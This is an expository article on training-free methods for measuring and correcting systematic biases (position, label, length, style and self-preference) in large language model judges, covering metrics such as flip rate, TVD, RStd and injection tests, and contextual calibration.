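# Training-free correction of systematic bias in large language model judgements

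## What a language-model judge outputs and what bias in it means

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, check summaries against their sources and supply rewards when training other models. Judges are attractive because they are cheap. Morandi (2026) notes in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* that a human rating takes minutes, while a judge call takes seconds and costs cents, and that one software release can trigger thousands of calls. But judges err in repeatable ways: some are lenient, some are strict, and many reward padding. Morandi writes that the gap between judge and human scores is often half a point or more on a scale from 1 to 5, which is enough to leave a developer unsure whether a new version got worse or the judge got harsher.

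Training-free methods adjust a judge's outputs without changing the judge itself. Retraining would be another remedy for bias, but many judges are commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change.

### The verdict and the number behind it

Judges work in three formats. In the yes-or-no format, the prompt contains one answer and a question about it, such as whether it is correct. In the rating format, the judge gives one answer a number, typically from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. In the choice format (pairwise comparison), the judge sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. Different formats can give conflicting results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges rate each answer twice, averaged the ratings, and checked whether judges also picked the higher-rated answer in a direct comparison. Often they did not,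 and even GPT-5-Chat, one of the more consistent judges, did poorly on the hard questions. A correction that works for a model's ratings may therefore fail for its choices.

Whatever the format, the model first computes a logit, a raw number, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total turns the logits into probabilities. Take a judge that must reply "Yes" or "No" to the question whether an answer is correct, and pretend that its vocabulary has only three tokens:

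| Next token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| No | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.260 |
| The | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

Only two of these tokens are verdicts, so the next step is to drop the third and rescale: 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.260) = 0.731. The judge's verdict is "Yes", with a probability of 73%. The log-odds of "Yes", the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, equal the difference between the logits, 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. Log-odds are convenient because a bias towards one option is an amount added to them. If this judge's bias adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" for every answer, subtracting it leaves −0.5, the probability of "Yes" falls to 38%, and the verdict flips.

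Model vocabularies have several tokens for each verdict, such as "Yes" with and without a leading space, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums the probabilities of each verdict's tokens before rescaling. According to the paper, the bare verdict reduces the resulting probability to one bit and loses most of the information about which answers are better than others. For ratings, the same approach gives an average weighted by probability. A judge that puts 10% on 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5 has an expected score of 4.2, while its printed verdict would be 4.

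Rescaling can hide a faulty reading. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that reads fixed-option decisions from open models, and they first check how much of the total probability falls on the permitted options. With one model, gpt-oss, a formatting fault made the tool read the probabilities at the wrong place in the reply. The permitted options' share of the probability there was 0.000, yet the rescaled answers still looked plausible.

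Token probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for the top 20 tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations and only for the top five. It also reports that Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 and that Anthropic never offered them for Claude. Even when they are available, they can be useless, as *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that they stay above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured data format.

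A second way to get a number is to ask the model the same question *n* times and count the positive verdicts. If there are *k*, then *k/n* estimates the probability of a positive verdict, as in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025). This works with any model whose replies have some randomness.

The third way is to have the judge write out its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. Earlier research found that these numbers were too high and clustered on round values, but Hsiao's tests suggest that advice against using them is out of date. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence worked better than token probabilities on tasks where human raters disagree, when the prompt warned the judge against overconfidence and had it argue both sides first. The same prompt lowered the older GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4 points on a set of fact-checking tasks. The best number to correct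 therefore depends on the model, and logits are often unavailable for the newest closed models.

### Bias, noise, ignorance and justified preference

Systematic bias is error in the same direction across many judgements. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a fixed bias and random noise. Averaging *n* repeated scores shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √*n* but leaves the bias unchanged. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes this point about judges that overrate wordy answers, a bias that more calls do not reduce.

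A judge's verdicts also vary between repeats. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeated verdicts 86.6% of the time, and it took about 11 repeats to reach 95%. Majority voting makes verdicts more consistent, but it also makes an error more frequent if the judge already makes it more than half the time. If a judge wrongly outputs "Yes" for a bad answer 60% of the time, the majority of 51 votes will be wrong about 93% of the time.

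Lack of ability is harder to tell from bias, because repeating the judgement removes neither. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as biased if its verdict shifts when something irrelevant to the task changes (the tone, the layout, a claim that most people prefer the other answer) while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has failed at arithmetic. It may repeat the same mistake each time it sees a question, but its mistakes across questions don't follow an irrelevant cue, so a correction has nothing to subtract.

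To test whether the shifts were systematic, Zhou and colleagues counted flips in both directions after adding irrelevant cues that favoured the worse answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times. Random changes would have produced about as many flips each way. The counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 384 and 291, a much smaller imbalance.

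Some preferences that look like bias are justified. Models tend to pick their own answers over those of other models, but a strong model's answers often are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers and pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still picked it 86% of the time. Even the 86% is not all bias, since a model that got a problem wrong will often fail to see why the other solution is right. For tasks without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers, and counts only the difference as self-preference.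 Without an outside standard like these, a correction for self-preference would also penalise a model's good answers.

### Kinds of bias

Six kinds of bias come up again and again:

- Position bias favours an answer because of where it stands in the prompt.
- Token bias favours an option label, such as "A", whatever answer it stands for.
- Score bias gives certain numbers on a rating scale too often, whatever the text.
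- Length bias favours the longer answer even when it is no better.
- Style bias favours surface features such as neat formatting, a confident tone or a show of citations.
- Model-family bias favours answers written by the judge itself or by its close relatives.

Position and token bias are easy to confuse. In the system that *PageRecall* (2026) describes, a model answering 50 multiple-choice questions chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the right answers were spread roughly evenly. D was also the last option, so these counts cannot distinguish a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the final position. Separating the two requires moving the answers between labels or the labels between positions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) did this and found that token bias was the larger cause, while position bias varied more across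 models and tasks.

The direction of a bias varies between judges. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tests which scores models prefer by asking them for random numbers. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest scores, Qwen and Mistral favoured 1, and Gemma favoured both ends of the scale. For yes-or-no questions, the AnyJev team reports more weight on "Yes", while Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate lean to "No" in all twelve open models they tested. A judge's lean towards certain answers before the content has any effect is its default preference, which many papers call the prior or the label bias. It has to be estimated separately for each judge and prompt.

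The first three kinds come from the answer format, and an experimenter can expose them by emptying or rearranging the prompt. Length, style and authorship are properties of the answers and often correlate with quality, so biases based on them are much harder to remove cleanly.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Much of this literature uses "calibration" in two senses. In the first, a probability is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that verdicts given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In the other sense, used in the method names "contextual calibration" and "batch calibration", it means correcting bias by removing a default preference. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) defines the word in the first sense and applies contextual calibration in the same paragraph.

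Removing bias can raise accuracy without improving calibration, as AnyJev shows. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts into 20 classes, removing position and label preferences raised average accuracy from 0.609 to 0.675, while the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) rose slightly, from 0.276 to 0.285. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a temperature, a single positive number that divides all the log-probabilities. This reduced the error to 0.099, though on its own a temperature cannot correct any verdict because it leaves the options in the same order. Matching the overall share of positive verdicts is also different from calibration, as *TriCalRAG* (2026) points out, because a judge can say "Yes" as often as people do and still assign the wrong probability to every case.

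*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) connects the two senses of bias by treating each bias as miscalibration within a group. Length bias, for example, means that among pairs where the first answer is longer, the judge's confidence in that answer exceeds the rate at which people choose it. Under this definition, making the judge's probabilities match human choices within every such group removes the bias.

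### What "training-free" covers

A method is training-free if the judge's weights stay unchanged. That is a statement about the judge only, and it leaves room for a good deal of learning elsewhere:

| Correction | What someone fits | Uses human labels or known answers | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a constant | One number per option | Not necessarily | No |
| Line or monotone curve | From a few numbers to a small network | Usually | No |
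| Decision trees on text embeddings | Many trees | Yes | Yes |
| Small network beside the judge | Thousands of weights or more | No, in UDA | Yes |
| Separate bias detector | A language model | Yes | Yes |

All five count as training-free under the definition. Some papers also use the term for methods that leave the weights unchanged but alter the judge's input instead of correcting its output. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) applies it to prompts that warn the judge about bias and to a second pass in which the judge reviews its own verdict.

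The last column of the table matters most. A constant or a curve uses only the judge's score, which limits what it can correct and makes its successes easy to interpret. For instance, a rising curve can make a lenient judge stricter, but it can't swap the order of two answers, so it can't stop a long answer from outscoring a better short one. A more flexible correction helps only with more data. Morandi compared a straight line with a small neural network that adjusts scores nonlinearly, using an artificially biased judge and GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones. With 100 rated examples, the two were about equally accurate per item. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 points, compared with 0.359 for the line.

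A correction that takes the answers as input can end up judging them itself. CallM, the method in *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE*, turns both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and fits trees to them using human preferences. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of about 4.6 points over five datasets. Some of that gain may well come from knowledge of human taste that the raw judge never had, which is welcome but doesn't remove a bias.

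The method in *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. Ten judges compare answers from ten models, and each judge's verdicts determine Elo ratings, a chess scoring system in which a win raises a player's score and a loss lowers it. A small network adjusts how much each comparison counts and is trained to pull every judge towards the average of all ten. The paper's claim that this "requires no additional fine-tuning" is true of the judges, but the network itself must be trained. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.651 to 0.812, but the plain average of the judges reached 0.89. When the team removed the inputs that describe the judge's own answer to the prompt, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human rankings dropped to 0.510. If most judges share a bias, pulling them together can reinforce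 it, a danger acknowledged in the paper.

The reasoning-based bias detector is the furthest from training-free. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,670 worked examples of bias analysis. The detector reads the answers and the judge's verdict and writes out whether it finds bias, and the judge then reconsiders. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, a judge of the same size, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went from 20% to 92% accuracy on a test where the correct answer was always much shorter than the wrong one. Such a large gain makes it doubtful that the frozen judge is still making the decision.

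### What a correction consumes

Sorting corrections by their inputs is more useful in practice, because each kind of input involves different assumptions. Some methods use probe inputs, such as the random words that *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) substitutes for the text, and assume that the judge has the same bias on nonsense as on real answers. Others, like *Batch Calibration* (2023), use past responses and treat the judge's average verdict as its default preference, which is wrong if most of the answers really were good. Swapped inputs don't require an assumption about the mix of answers, but they do require extra calls. Human labels can reveal errors that the other three miss, if the labelled examples resemble the new ones and neither the judge nor the raters have drifted since.

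Many methods use both unlabelled data and known answers, and their use of known answers is sometimes easy to overlook. Bhatt and Ivanova subtract an average of past responses, but they need an answer key to choose the questions for that average, about 100 in which every right answer occurs equally often. AnyJev estimates its label preference from unlabelled inputs, but Zhang and colleagues set that correction's strength to 0.75 by scoring 230 combinations of model and question against known answers.

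## How judge bias is measured and what each measure misses

To test a bias correction, researchers need a measure that should fall when the correction works. They use about half a dozen such measures, and a bad judge can score well on any one of them.

### Answer shares and recall

The simplest measure compares how often the judge gives each answer with how often that answer is right. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

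TVD = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|

Here G(x) is the share of questions whose right answer is x, and M(x) is the share of questions to which the judge answers x. The TVD is the smallest share of verdicts that would have to change for the two sets of shares to match. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* reports that on 1,000 four-option questions, with 250 right answers at each letter, the old model LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. The gaps from 25% add up to 23.8 points, and the TVD is half that, or 0.119.

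TVD compares only the judge's overall share of each answer with the true share, so opposite errors cancel. A yes-or-no judge that accepts 20 bad answers and rejects 20 good ones has a TVD of 0. Calculating TVD also requires knowing the true shares. Bhatt and Ivanova met this requirement by testing on questions where every option is right equally often, but developers rarely have such data for the answers they want judged. A lower TVD also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Bhatt and Ivanova corrected Llama-3.1-8B on humanities exam questions, its TVD fell from 0.125 to 0.064, but its accuracy also fell by 0.7 points.

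Recall is less sensitive to an uneven mix of right answers. The recall of option C is the share of questions with the right answer at C that the judge gets right. A judge with no preference among letters should have about the same recall for each, so the standard deviation of the recalls (RStd) measures bias. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) writes it out for *k* options with recalls *r*₁ to *r*ₖ and mean *r̄*:

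RStd = √[ (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

The 2023 study that introduced RStd also tested models with every right answer moved to A, then to B, then C, then D. LLaMA-30B's accuracy was 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2% respectively, a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo was 14 points more accurate with the answers in their original positions, but LLaMA-30B was more accurate when every right answer was at A. Measuring bias with RStd requires known answers and assumes that their positions are random. If the hardest questions happened to have their answers at D, an unbiased judge would appear biased against D.

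### Verdicts after a swap

The flip rate can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The experimenter presents each question with its options in several orders and counts the questions for which the judge's chosen text changes. A judge that replies "A" in two orders has flipped if "A" labels a different text in each.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how flips relate to answer shares. Suppose a question has four options, rotated so that each text appears once under each letter. If the model picks the same text every time, its four verdicts fall on four different letters and leave the overall shares even. Only questions on which the model flips, or changes its chosen text, can make the shares uneven. The standard deviation of the letter shares therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew, the paper's term for the standard deviation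 of the shares among flipping questions. A model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 and one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30 both have a standard deviation of 0.03.

When each text appears under each letter, the flip rate is also a factor in RStd, and this can hide what a correction did. In tests of open models, two corrections each lowered the average RStd from 0.064 to 0.036. One divided out an estimated letter preference and left the flip rate almost unchanged. The other combined the probabilities from each order and its reverse and removed about a third of the flips.

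A low flip rate partly reflects high accuracy. A question that flips has at least one wrong verdict, so with *K* options and accuracy *A* the flip rate cannot exceed *K*(1 − *A*). A judge that compares pairs and is right 95% of the time can flip on at most 10% of them. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. However, the flip rate misses errors that a judge repeats in every order. Combining the two orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions that models got wrong in every order by 6.2 points.

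A high flip rate can come from noise or from position bias, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell them apart in some cases. If a judge picks the answer it favours with probability *p* each time, its verdict flips between the two orders with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above one half. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, so noise of this kind cannot explain its rate. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer with probability *q* would flip with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and 78.8% corresponds to *q* = 0.88. Llama 3.1 flipped on 47.3% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%, and either noise or position bias could explain those rates.

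Two older statistics do a similar job, and *CalibraEval* (2024) applies both to judges. Fleiss' kappa treats the different orders as different raters and discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *CalibraEval* mistakenly prints the formula with Pₒ in the denominator. Suppose a judge agrees with itself on 80% of pairs. If half its picks are the answer listed first in the data file, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If the file usually lists the stronger answer first and the judge picks the first-listed answer 85% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.745 and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22. Comparing kappas across datasets is therefore risky.

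For scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between answers. *CalibraEval* reports two versions, and a gap between them can reveal position bias. Suppose three answers score 2, 3 and 4 when each is shown first, and 3, 4 and 5 when each is shown second. This constant one-point bonus for being second doesn't affect ICC(3,k), which equals 1, but it lowers ICC(2,k) to 0.8.

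### Agreement with people

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match human labels or known answers. For scores, the usual measure is correlation with human scores, which does not detect leniency because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compares scores from DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same 595 outputs. The scores had a correlation of 0.895, which the paper takes as support for its judging method. But Gemini's scores were 0.122 higher on average, a larger gap than the standard deviation of the differences (0.090). That gap would hardly matter when ranking systems, but the choice of judge could decide which systems pass if the pass mark were fixed.

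Accuracy also misses some biases. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models, which are judges trained to output a single score, with accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0%. After the team added irrelevant cues, the first lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 11.4%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy or correlation alone can hide a judge's peculiarities. Of the four judges it compares, all but Skywork had a length bias.

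Calibration error within groups (average confidence minus observed frequency, taken group by group) makes such peculiarities visible. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 60% of pairs, whichever answer is longer. The judge's average confidence in the first answer is 75% when that answer is longer and 45% when it is shorter. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is 60% and the judge seems perfectly calibrated. Within the groups the errors are +15 and −15 points, and that is length bias. The price is human labels for every group, and somebody has to suspect length in the first place. (Multicalibration, which demands small errors in many overlapping groups at once, is the basis of one correction for length and style.)

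### Three imaginary judges

The table compares four judges on a hypothetical test made of pairs of answers, with one right answer in each pair. Every pair appears in both orders, and the longer answer is right half the time. One judge always picks "A", one picks at random, one always picks the longer answer, and one is perfect.

| Measure | Always "A" | Coin | Longer answer | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
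| TVD of answer shares | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RStd | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Confidence error, first answer longer | +50 points | 0 | +50 points | 0 |
| Confidence error, first answer shorter | +50 points | 0 | −50 points | 0 |

The coin answers at random, yet it has perfect answer shares, equal recall and no calibration error in either group. Its flip rate and accuracy reveal the problem. Accuracy does not distinguish the three bad judges, although they would need quite different corrections. Removing the first judge's preference for "A" would turn it into something like the second.

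The judge that picks the longer answer is the most worrying. It passes every test based on swapping the order of the answers, because swapping doesn't change their length. Its accuracy is poor here only because length doesn't help identify the right answer in this test. If the longer answer were right 70% of the time, as may happen with ordinary chatbot answers, this judge would score 70% and seem reasonably accurate.

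A report on a judge's bias should include at least the flip rate, the direction in which the flipped verdicts lean, and accuracy, which Ok and colleagues recommend together. These three are enough for order and label biases. For length, style or authorship bias, the report also needs a measure specific to the suspected feature, either calibration error by group or an injection test.

### Injection tests

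An injection test adds an irrelevant feature to the judge's input and counts how many verdicts change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on six judges. In the length test, GPT-4o lengthened one answer in a pair without adding new content. In the authority test, it added an invented book citation. In other tests, the answers were unchanged, but the judge was told that 90% of people preferred one of them, or which models had written them. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

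Judges also change their verdicts when the input stays the same, so Ye and colleagues repeated each judgement on the untouched input and called the share of identical verdicts the consistency rate. On preference data, GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts after learning the names of the models. Its consistency rate on the same data was 85.6%, so the names had no measurable effect. Without this control, the changes could be mistaken for a bias affecting one verdict in seven. On factual questions, its consistency rate was 99.0%, but changing the emotional tone of an answer cut agreement to 65.3%, a much larger drop than noise could explain. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current judges, but tests of bias still need a control.

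The robustness rate counts every changed verdict the same way, whether the new verdict is better or worse. It also measures bias only if the injected feature is irrelevant to the answer's quality. Emotional rewriting generally made an answer less likely to be chosen, but this may not be a bias, because a maths solution that expresses sadness about its result is arguably worse writing.

Zhou and colleagues built a stricter test from pairs with human preference labels. For seven features of the text, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, the team put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. For most of these edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better, and the team dropped the pairs that failed. This left 4,504 pairs covering 12 biases. The bias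 sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong:

BSR = (verdicts that go from right to wrong) / (verdicts right before the injection)

| Judge | Length | Neat formatting | Claimed majority | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
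| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

A judge's overall rate is a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular use. o4-mini and Kimi-K2 have the same overall rate, but length skewed o4-mini's judgements more than twice as often as Kimi-K2's, and of the two, only Kimi-K2 had a problem with position. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned specifically for judging, did worst of all.

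BSR counts only verdicts that were correct at first, which excludes most errors due to plain inability but not those due to noise. A judge that tossed a coin would have a BSR of 50%, worse than any judge in the study, because half of its correct verdicts would turn wrong on the next toss. A judge that always says "A" would score 0%, the best possible score, on every rewritten text as long as the order stayed the same. Also counting the verdicts that change from wrong to right corrects for the coin's random changes. By this net count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 2.1 points of accuracy, a smaller effect than its BSR of 10.2% suggests, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 21.5 points.

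The test drops any pair in which the injected cue misleads Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may omit the most misleading cases. The statements about gender and race appear only before the better answer, so the test can detect a penalty for them but not a bonus. Some of that penalty may not be bias, since a judge can reasonably mark an answer down for opening with an off-topic sentence.

### When a judge favours its own answers

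Self-preference is harder to measure because changing who wrote an answer also changes its text. A simple approach is to compare the judge's score for its own answer with the scores other judges give it. When Ye and colleagues did this, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers 9.4% higher than the other judges did, and ChatGPT rated its own 16.6% lower. But this comparison cannot separate self-preference from general strictness, because a judge that is strict with every answer will also be strict with its own.

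Checkable answers solve part of the problem, because they let researchers single out the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, as Chen and colleagues did. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show why it helps to keep these cases apart. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, L the judge's average probability of choosing it in those pairs, and I the same probability in the pairs where its answer is worse. The overall gap between self-votes and deserved wins is then

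Bias = (1 − Acc) · I − Acc · (1 − L)

The first term measures unearned credit, and the second measures merit the judge missed. When Acc is 0.5, I is 0.4 and L is 0.6, the terms cancel and the judge appears unbiased, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

Even I can mix self-preference with ordinary error, since a model that got a question wrong may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer and find another model whose answer lost to the same reference. The judge then compares that model's answer with the reference. Neither answer is the judge's own, so the rate at which it chooses the losing one shows how often it errs on such questions anyway. Subtracting that rate leaves the preference for its own text.

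On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, which was 4.7 points lower than the average it gave other models' wrong answers. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points higher than the average it gave other models' wrong answers, so a large bias remained after controlling for how it judged those answers. Over 37,448 comparisons in reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias was concentrated in certain models, especially the larger Qwen2.5 models, and the ranking of the most biased models changed.

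The control assumes that two losing answers are equally bad, but one may contain a subtle slip and the other nonsense. The team checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and the conclusions held, with wider error margins. Some groups are very small. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, got only 20 of the maths problems wrong. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer had lost. If the substitute answer comes from a model in the judge's family, the subtraction also removes any bias towards that family along with the judge's mistakes.

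*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality by matching each model's answers with equally good ones from other models. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with the matched ones, in both orders. Its self-preference score is the rate at which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, so it tended to prefer other models' answers. Seventeen of the 20 models had scores significantly different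 from zero, and nine of those scores were negative.

The baseline corrects for less than the paper suggests. Its definition counts every outside pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the model gives the same verdict in both orders. This adjusts for position bias but not for the model's stylistic preferences. A model that favours bullet points and also writes them will pick its own answers over equally good ones, and the method will count this as self-preference even though the model would favour anyone's bullet points just as much.

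A score near zero can also mean that the model isn't judging the answers at all. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answer in both orders in 25% of pairs, match its baseline exactly and appear unbiased. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference score of −0.001, but it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, against a baseline of 0.7%. It hardly ever gave the same verdict in both orders, much like a judge that always says "A". To exclude such judges, Yang and colleagues also check whether a model picks the better answer in at least 80% of pairs where the answers' scores differ by 2.5 points or more.

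Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. They had four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge every pairing of the four families' answers on 194 prompts. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality, and this statistic correlated with the families' strength at 0.95. It was +0.160 for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and −0.004 for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. The team instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers received 0.620 of the available support from the Qwen judge and 0.544 on average from the other three. Yi's answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 on average from the other three. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points, so the apparent difference between them came from the quality of the answers. Across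 the four families, this own-family preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

This comparison uses the other three judges' verdicts as the standard of quality, so it would miss an error common to all four. As an outside check, the team used 248 pairs on which two human annotators had agreed. Adding the human verdict to a regression barely changed the estimated effect of family, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. The family effect fell by 61%, however, when a regression on all the pairs included how predictable the text was to the judge, measured by the judge's average log-probability per token. Judges may therefore be responding more to familiar wording than to family itself, though the regression cannot establish the cause.

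## Estimating the judge's default preference from inputs without content

The most direct way to measure a judge's default preference is to replace the answer in the prompt with "N/A", keep the rest unchanged, and read the probability of each verdict. If the judge still favours "Yes", the answer cannot be the reason, and a developer can subtract that preference from verdicts on real answers. This method needs a few extra calls and access to token probabilities, but no human labels.

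### Dividing out the default preference

The correction assumes that two things multiply to produce the judge's output. One is the default preference π(y) for verdict y. The other is the evidence E(x, y), the support that the content of answer x gives to that verdict:

P(y | x) ∝ π(y) · E(x, y)

Dividing the observed probabilities by π leaves the evidence, which the developer then rescales to add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives an answer 70% for "Yes" but gives "N/A" 80%:

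| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the answer | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| First row divided by second | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Rescaled | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The verdict flips to "No". Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the same correction in log-odds is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. The judge gave "Yes" a lower probability for this answer than for no answer, so the answer's content must have lowered that probability.

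Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, use Bayes' rule to work out what this leaves out. In the terms of a yes-or-no judge, their result is

true log-odds = judge's log-odds + label-marginal shift + class-conditional shift

The label-marginal shift is the log-odds of a good answer in the actual mix of good and bad answers, minus the log-odds of the judge's default preference. The class-conditional shift corrects the judge's error in assessing the answer itself and can vary between answers. Dividing by the default preference gives the true log-odds if the class-conditional shift is zero and good and bad answers are equally common.

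The second condition is easy to overlook. If 80% of the answers in the example really are good, the judge's default preference matches the true mix, and removing it makes the verdict worse. The developer then has to add log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 back, which restores the original 70% and the verdict "Yes".

### Contextual calibration

The method comes from work on text classification, done before language models were commonly used as judges. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy at labelling film reviews could change from 54% to 93% when they reordered the four worked examples in the prompt. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and common words. These biases usually just shifted its predictions towards one label. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, but requiring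 a probability of 68% instead of 50% for "Positive" would have made it 94% accurate.

Finding that threshold takes known answers. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates it without them:

1. Keep the instructions and worked examples, and put "N/A" in place of the text to classify.
2. Read the probability of each label and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Repeat with an empty string and with the placeholder that some models use for a hidden word, and average the three results.
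4. For each real text, divide every label's probability by its average from step 3 and choose the label with the highest result.

When the prompt included one negative and one positive review as examples, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. This estimate applies only to that prompt, so any change to the wording, the examples or their order requires repeating the first three steps.

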